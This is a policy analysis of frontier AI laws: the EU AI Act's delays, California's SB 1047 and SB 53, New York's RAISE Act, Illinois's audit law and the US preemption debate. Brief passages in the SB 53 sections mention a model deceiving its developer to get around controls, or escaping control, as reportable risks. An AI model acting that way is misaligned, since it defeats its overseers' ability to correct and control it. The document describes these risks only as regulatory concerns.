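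The Commission refused on 4 July. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be no pause and no grace period. The duties for models began on 2 August as planned.

The Commission refused to delay despite considerable pressure from Washington. Vice President JD Vance had warned at a summit in Paris in February that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that criticised the code as too burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act. The Commission had also been softening its own language. Virkkunen promised in Paris that the code would create no "extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it.

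### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed one for part of the Act. It was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, including the one on data protection. The Council gave final approval to the AI amendments on 29 June 2026. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

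The Omnibus gave the business leaders roughly the delay they had asked for on high-risk systems, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission had not proposed to change Articles 53 and 55, which have bound developers since August 2025.

For the hiring tool, this means that between August 2026 and December 2027 OpenAI must document its model and give information to the firm that builds on it, but the firm and the bank don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements that the information was meant to help with. This is closer to the opposite of what Microsoft and OpenAI asked the EU to do in 2022, which was to regulate the uses of AI and not the models.

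Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with industry papers and finds many of the same demands in both. It also counts 38 meetings between Meta and MEPs from parties to the right of the centre-right in the current parliamentary term, compared with one meeting with a far-right MEP in the whole previous term. The overlap is real, but the comparison covers the proposals, not the law as adopted, and European manufacturers wanted the delay at least as much as American developers did.

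### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer in the first two months after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A quick fine was unlikely because the Commission must first gather evidence and give the company a chance to respond.

The Commission had also told signatories that, in the first year, it would regard them as acting in good faith if they hadn't carried out every commitment immediately after signing, and would help them comply. It said it would enforce the duties in full from August 2026.

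Developers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. For now, the Commission can apply the full set of duties only to models released since the rules began.

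## "Protect open release and small developers": California's SB 1047 in 2024

In February 2024, two months after the EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that dealt only with catastrophes. Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, as LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* reported, and most of the fight came afterwards.

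### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the speed in the European Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 57 million chip-hours, so they cost more than $100 million only if an hour on one chip costs more than about $1.75. As computation became cheaper, the cost limit would have exempted models that the compute limit alone would have covered.

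The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had no cost threshold. It also covered models trained with less computation if they were likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final text dropped that clause.

The bill addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model that committed serious crimes with little human oversight, and other similarly grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

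If Meta wanted to train a model above both limits, it would first have to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe Meta's tests, including how they allowed for changes users might make later, and say when Meta would shut the model down. Meta would have to publish a copy, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous, and give the state's attorney general the full text on request.

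Before release, Meta would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would check Meta's compliance every year. Meta would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

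Meta would judge for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, without needing a licence or an official's approval. But the attorney general could disagree and sue. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computation cost $150 million, the maximum would be $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for each later one. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop.

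Developers would not be allowed to stop employees or contractors from reporting violations of these rules to the authorities, or to punish them for doing so. This protection would extend to warnings about critical harm from models too small for the bill to cover. Cloud companies would have to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

### What a developer can control

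Once Meta publishes a Llama model, it can't control how people change or use their copies. Opponents of the bill argued that if Meta were liable for the misuse of those copies, its only safe choice would be to stop publishing models.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made this argument to Wiener in a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that small companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies release them. University researchers depend on these models too, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in *Fortune* that month that the bill would hurt academic work. The objection was serious because the $100 million limit would not protect a start-up or laboratory from losing the free model it used.

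Anthropic, which doesn't publish its own models' parameters, disagreed about responsibility. Anthropic (2024) argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer isn't to blame because it could not realistically have prevented this. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it owes the public some effort to look for and prevent catastrophic misuse. This argument is convincing for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but less so for a published model, since users can remove the refusals, and the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is the decision to publish.

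The bill would not have stopped open release in 2024. Meta's largest model that summer, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, little more than a third of the bill's threshold. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Meta's leading model would have crossed the threshold within a year.

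Meta could still have published such a model, but only after testing whether someone could adapt it to give real help with, say, making a biological weapon. Wiener's supporters wanted developers to do this testing before release because a published model cannot be withdrawn. Lofgren objected that there were not yet standardized tests that could measure this risk with confidence. Uncertain results would have been a bigger problem for open developers, who could not withdraw their models later, even though the bill made no distinction between open and closed models.

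Lofgren also pointed to a federal report from July 2024, which advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. The report was good evidence about existing models, but the bill was mostly about later ones.

Her objection to "kill switches" was weaker. She thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Yet thousands of firms were already building products on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could withdraw. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, so Meta would not have had to be able to disable a copy of Llama on a start-up's own computers.

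### The start-ups' case

Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, launched a website urging Californians to write to their legislators. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called the claim "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

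Wiener was right that the bill's text did not make an honest failure to foresee misuse a crime. The versions before August required a company officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly swearing to something false. Andreessen Horowitz had a better version of the objection, that an officer would have to swear to the size of risks nobody could measure. A nervous lawyer would tell the officer to list every conceivable disaster, making the certificates long and nearly useless.

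Wiener's main reply was that the bill didn't apply to small companies, because few could spend $100 million on training a model. Andreessen Horowitz answered that many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But a company that raises $150 million also has to pay its staff, and it usually trains more than one model. A start-up that spent over $100 million on one training run could probably afford an audit.

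The firm also wrote that three existing models, Llama 3.1, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, already exceeded one of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations. This was a misreading, because that threshold was for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The three models counted as new models, for which the threshold was 10^26.

Wiener said that existing law already made developers liable for harm. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the victims of a cyberattack on a power station have no contract with the model's developer, and may suffer much more than financial loss. The firm was right that the bill's audits, protocols and fines were new.

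Andreessen Horowitz was also right that the bill had no clear link to California, since the final definition of a developer doesn't mention doing business in the state. The firm expected courts to confine the law to California, which would let developers escape it by moving. Wiener thought moving would not help them, but no court ever had to decide the question.

Some opponents portrayed the bill as a trick by the market leaders to keep newcomers out. Transformer found that no big technology company publicly supported it that summer, and all the leading AI developers were either lobbying against it or belonged to associations that were. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI.

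### The August amendments

Wiener announced major changes to the bill on 15 August, when it left the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's co-sponsors, goes through the changes. The table compares the five most disputed rules with what companies had asked for.

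| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Who had asked for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division writes guidance and receives developers' certificates | An existing agency writes guidance, rules for auditors and new compute thresholds, under a nine-member board | Anthropic wanted no new division; Andreessen Horowitz objected to its wide discretion |
| Perjury | An officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | An officer signs a statement of compliance, and the bill creates no new crime | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator's start-ups |
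| Standard of care | The protocol must give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | The developer must take "reasonable care", and the quality of its protocol counts as evidence | Anthropic wanted the protocol to count; Andreessen Horowitz called the old standard vague |
| Enforcement before harm | The attorney general can seek fines for violations that have harmed nobody | Fines require actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but a court can still order a company to stop | Anthropic |
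| Fine-tuned models | A firm that fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations takes on a developer's duties | The fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Anthropic proposed $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater; Andreessen Horowitz complained that cost didn't matter |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" reduced the legal risk for an honest developer. The new standard, which courts have long used in negligence cases, depends on how a sensible company would behave rather than on how safe the result must be. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and still missed a danger would have a good defence.

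Anthropic cared most about enforcement. Its July letter argued that the state would probably get the details wrong, because even the companies were still learning. Anthropic's executives had spent months writing its safety policy, and they still found many ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic therefore wanted companies to choose their own precautions and be liable if poor ones contributed to a catastrophe.

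That would leave room for better methods, but a company takes more care only if it expects to be able to pay. A fine of 10% of the training cost is tiny compared with the harm from an attack that kills thousands, and full damages could bankrupt the developer before the victims received much. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could ask a court to stop a dangerous release, though California law normally requires a threat of irreparable injury for such an order.

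Anthropic also got rid of a rule requiring uniform prices for access to models and computing power. But it failed to remove the identity checks on cloud customers or to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was about halfway between the original and what the company had wanted. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it wasn't certain.

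Anthropic listed honesty first among the bill's benefits. Several companies already had safety policies like the protocols in the bill, but nothing stopped them from misleading the public about their policies or test results. Anthropic still worried that the state might use the audits or court orders too aggressively. It blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who had waited until very late to remove unnecessary burdens.

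### Opponents and supporters after the amendments

The opponents had different reasons, and amendments could satisfy only some of them. An Assembly committee analysis, cited by Transformer, listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. OpenAI wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, not individual states, an objection that no amendment to a California bill could meet.

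In a letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, eight industry and policy groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They acknowledged that Wiener had made changes in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. They also objected that nobody could determine the "average market price" of cloud computing, since large customers negotiate their own discounts. This was a fair point about models near the $100 million limit, though the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimates.

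Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Anna Eshoo, whose district was in Silicon Valley, had also written to Newsom against the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, after reading the amendments. They welcomed the public safety reports and the protection for whistleblowers, but still thought there was too little evidence for such restrictive rules. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment needed to make weapons, because a model published in another state would still reach California over the internet.

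Lofgren and Eshoo also saw a danger in exempting small firms. If only a few large companies had to comply, those companies could shape the rules to protect their own power. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted a way for small firms to meet the same requirements safely. Andreessen Horowitz wanted nearly the opposite, a law that didn't cover start-ups.

Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, even though his company xAI would have had the same duties as OpenAI if it trained a large enough model. He wrote on X that it was a tough call, but that California should probably pass the bill.

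The Assembly approved the bill two days later, 41 to 9, and more members added their votes afterwards. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks. Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models it covered and to the evidence behind the bill.

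Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 1047 did have this gap, as it lacked the separate, lower threshold that President Biden's executive order set for models trained mainly on biological data. From 2027 the state agency could have lowered the general compute threshold, but it could not have removed the $100 million limit.

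Closing the gap would have required the bill to cover cheaper models, and so more of the companies Wiener was trying to spare. The April version's clause on models with equivalent performance would have covered some of these models, though not necessarily a narrow biological one. Newsom did not explain in his message how he would have protected the public from small models without burdening small developers.

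He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Microsoft and OpenAI had made the same argument in Brussels. A covered model would have needed the same tests even if its customers only translated menus. But the tests were for critical harm, and a developer can't know before release that none of its users will try to make a weapon with the model. Rules for sensitive uses are better suited to problems like bias in the hiring tool, which SB 1047 didn't address.

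Newsom wanted any law to be based on evidence and keep up with the technology. The bill did more of this than his message suggests. Developers had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, review their protocols every year and take account of changes in industry practice. From 2027, the state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year based on new research. The evidence of catastrophic risk was still thin, as Lofgren had pointed out, and Anthropic's estimate that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years was a forecast. But Newsom agreed that California must act before a catastrophe, which means acting partly on forecasts.

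Newsom's veto message refers only in general terms to the danger of holding back innovation, and doesn't mention open-source models, start-ups or liability, the subjects of the loudest campaign against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto for the same general reason, saying that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024). Wiener answered on X that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

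*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the highest count of the Assembly's vote, 49 to 15. Even that was five short of the 54 votes needed to override the veto in the 80-member house. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading AI experts would advise the state. Wiener used their recommendations the following year for a narrower bill, SB 53.

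## "Disclosure first": California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025

The experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 published their report on 17 June 2025. Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 would hurt academic research; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group did not endorse any bill. A California State Senate press release summed up its approach as "trust, but verify". Senator Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to put much of the report into law.

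### Why disclosure came first

Legislators had to act on limited evidence or wait until it might be too late. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, called this an "evidence dilemma", and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes the passage. Disclosure rules let legislators act before they know which safeguards work. Any set of tests prescribed by law in 2025 would probably include some useless ones. Legislators can instead require every developer to publish its own methods and report what goes wrong, then use that information to decide later which methods to make compulsory.

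Newsom's experts supported this by citing the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers also know more about their products' dangers than anyone else. The experts recommended compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, and wider protection for whistleblowers. Many existing statutes protect only people who report a violation of the law. They might not protect an employee who reports that her company released a model without following its own safety policy, which is dangerous but may be legal.

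Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025). Anthropic (2025) contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It also argued that companies building ever more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals unless the law required it of everyone.

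Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so SB 53 would require little more of it. But Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies, so the bill gave Anthropic no great advantage over them. SB 53 let companies choose their own precautions, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024, but left out the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed alongside that freedom.

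### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that had raised a billion dollars and trained a leading model would therefore avoid most of the duties if it had little revenue.

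The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover a biased hiring tool, regardless of how many people it harms.

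#### The published framework

A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the level of ability at which it would treat a model as potentially catastrophic;
- the safeguards it applies at that level, and whether outsiders test them;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft;
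- how it handles the risks of using a model inside the company, including a model that gets around human oversight.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must say in general terms what it removed and why.

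#### Reports at release

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, covering basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers don't need approval to release a model, and the law doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous one.

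#### Internal use

A company can use a powerful model internally for months, for instance to write its own software, before releasing it to customers. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The experts had wanted oversight of internal testing, warning that a sufficiently capable model may deceive its developer to achieve its aims. The Assembly committee added that reports at release cover only released models, while the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

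#### Incidents

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's parameters counts as such an incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. The EU code of practice requires a first report of such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. SB 53 requires a report before any harm occurs in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

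#### Employees and penalties

A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be at least 3%. The clause on these fines covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but can't be fined under that clause for failing to do so.

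### Promises that companies write themselves

Suppose one company's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and another's promises only to consider outside tests where appropriate. If neither uses outside testers, the attorney general can fine the first company but probably not the second. SB 53 gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The 30-day rule has a similar weakness, because a company can loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version and publish the change weeks later.

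A supporter of the law could answer that vagueness is now visible, because the second company has to address outside testing in public, where customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with the first. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, which closes a gap Anthropic had complained about in 2024. But comparison only helps if the published text is specific, and Anthropic wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards.

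Newsom's experts had also put weight on independent evaluation, the "verify" half of their slogan. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed them "to address opposition concerns", along with much else:

- It cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- It raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
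- It took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, so outside testers and auditors are not protected.
- It took away the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers. The Department of Technology now only makes recommendations.
- It made the assessments of internal use confidential.

These changes leave it mostly to employees to check whether a company keeps its promises. The attorney general can sue over a broken promise but must first learn of it, and the law gives the office no express right to read the parts of the framework that the company redacted. SB 1047 would have required developers to give the attorney general the full safety protocol on request.

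### The industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, CCIA and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter that the committee quotes, they complained that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a judge is unlikely to impose the maximum for such an error. The groups also thought 15 days might be too short to establish what had happened, but the law requires only a short statement, which the developer can amend later.

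Their point about size was better. They quoted the experts' warning against thresholds based on the developer, since small companies can build risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 uses such a threshold. But removing it would have put the full duties on small firms, and the law could still have missed a risky model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The associations were also right that summaries of a model's dangers would be valuable to foreign spies and criminals. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to the summaries, and how well it protects them will matter more than the wording of the law.

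Another objection is that each state's law gives developers more compliance work. Even Anthropic would have preferred a federal law to a "patchwork of state regulations", though it didn't want to wait for one. To limit this, SB 53 blocks California's cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject, and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incidents in place of its own. Other states can still choose different deadlines and forms.

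These concessions won over some former opponents. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued that the time to address severe risks might soon run out.

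The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computation for training frontier models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, or a smaller model that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs (distillation) for over $5 million. The EU's count of training computation leaves out the parent model, so New York's definition was better at covering small models distilled from large ones. But a company that had only distilled a rival's model would usually not have been covered, since it would not have spent $100 million.

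Before deploying a model, the developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own. The bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and testing, so the ban could have applied even to a dangerous model that was used only inside the company.

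Developers had to report incidents within 72 hours. These included the theft of a model's parameters and serious failures of its safeguards, if they showed that the risk of critical harm had grown. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation.

The bill did not protect whistleblowers or require audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York "initially passed" an audit requirement that negotiators later stripped out. If an earlier version of the bill contained one, it was removed before the final vote in June.

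### What changed when Hochul signed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it soon afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how New York governors negotiate such "chapter amendments" with a bill's sponsors and legislative leaders. In her memorandum, Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

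The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replace nearly all of the act's text with California's. They remove the ban on deploying dangerous models, the duty to add safeguards, the requirement for detailed test records, the clause on distillation and the attorney general's express power to seek a court order. They also replace the test based on spending with California's $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their previous level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

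Industry groups that held fundraisers for Hochul pushed hard for her first proposals, which would have cut the maximum fine to $1 million and extended the deadline for incident reports to 15 days, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. They got most of the cut in fines but not the longer deadline. The New York Law Journal (2025) also attributes the governor's milder approach to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. It is less clear who wanted the ban on deployment removed. Copying California's law would have removed it anyway, and Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed that alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

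The 72-hour deadline remained, but it now applies to California's narrower list of incidents. Developers no longer have to report a theft of model parameters if nobody is hurt.

In other respects New York's law is stricter than California's. It requires developers' frameworks to describe their methods "in detail", a phrase SB 53 lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers at their expense. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and can be fined $1,000 a day if they don't. This is closer to a register than a licence, since the statement contains nothing about safety. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. Anthropic had wanted regulators to have some power of this kind,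 but California's must ask the legislature to add requirements.

| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million, or distillation from such a model for over $5 million; developer has spent over $100 million in total | Same as SB 53 |
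| Duty before release | Test, take reasonable care, and withhold the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a framework, and a report by the time of release | Publish a protocol, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Same as SB 53 |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | None |
| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages and court orders | No new liability for harm; employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney general can seek court orders; no new right for victims to sue | Fines only; no new right for victims to sue |
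| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither version of the RAISE Act makes developers liable for cyberattacks and other disasters that their systems enable, although Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that developers "will be liable" for them. A victim would have to rely on other laws, and both versions let the developer argue that someone else was responsible.

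### Illinois requires audits

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues count it as the third state law of its kind. From January 2028, companies with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and its fines are the same as New York's.

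According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the auditors will check whether a company has followed its own standards. This would expose a company that promised outside tests and never arranged them, but would do little about one that promised only to consider them. A developer that pays its own auditor also may not rehire a demanding one. Audits still make it harder for a company to break a written promise unnoticed, whereas SB 53 relies largely on whistleblowers to reveal such breaches.

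Most of the technology lobby fought SB 315, but Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Anthropic claims to have been the first AI developer to do so, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the legislature for "a thoughtful framework for frontier AI safety". OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Lehane later called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. Endorsing SB 315 was also a change from August 2024, when OpenAI told Wiener that frontier models were a matter for the federal government.

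Lawyers disagree about what the three states have created. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the laws "essentially a national framework". The second description seems closer for the published frameworks, at least in California and New York, where one document can largely satisfy both laws. But the rules on incident reports are less uniform. A developer has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, so in practice it will have to meet New York's deadline.

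## "One national rule in place of state laws": the US preemption campaign

The industry's larger worry was how many other states would follow California and New York with their own rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). From March 2025, several companies and then the Trump administration pressed for federal preemption of such laws. Only some supporters offered binding federal duties in exchange.

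### The case for one rule

OpenAI trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California required a safer training method, OpenAI would be unlikely to train a separate model for Texas, so California's law would in practice govern the whole country. The White House relied on this argument in a March 2026 legislative framework, which called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and concluded that states should not regulate it, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

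That is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but a weaker reason to block state laws before it does. Large states often affect other states when they regulate products. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs it affects.

The second argument is about cost. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned at a debate in December 2026 that states could define AI products differently. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep. Schruers thought such conflicts would cost small businesses most and might drive some services out of a state. CCIA has estimated, using its own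 assumptions, that the federal government would gain $600 billion from preemption through 2035.

But few of the 131 laws were about frontier developers. By the summer of 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had such laws, and all three put most of the duties on large companies. The cost argument is stronger for rules on chatbots, age checks and hiring tools, yet the main bills of 2026 would have left most of those rules in place.

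National security is a better argument for federal control of frontier models in particular. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and only the federal government can negotiate with China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, also warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A state emergency office probably can't judge the quality of a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons, but it doesn't need classified information to check whether a company published a safety plan.

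### A federal standard, or only a bar on state law

Opponents answered that Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so removing the state laws would leave developers with no binding rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled for two decades. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, said states could try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He wanted Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud.

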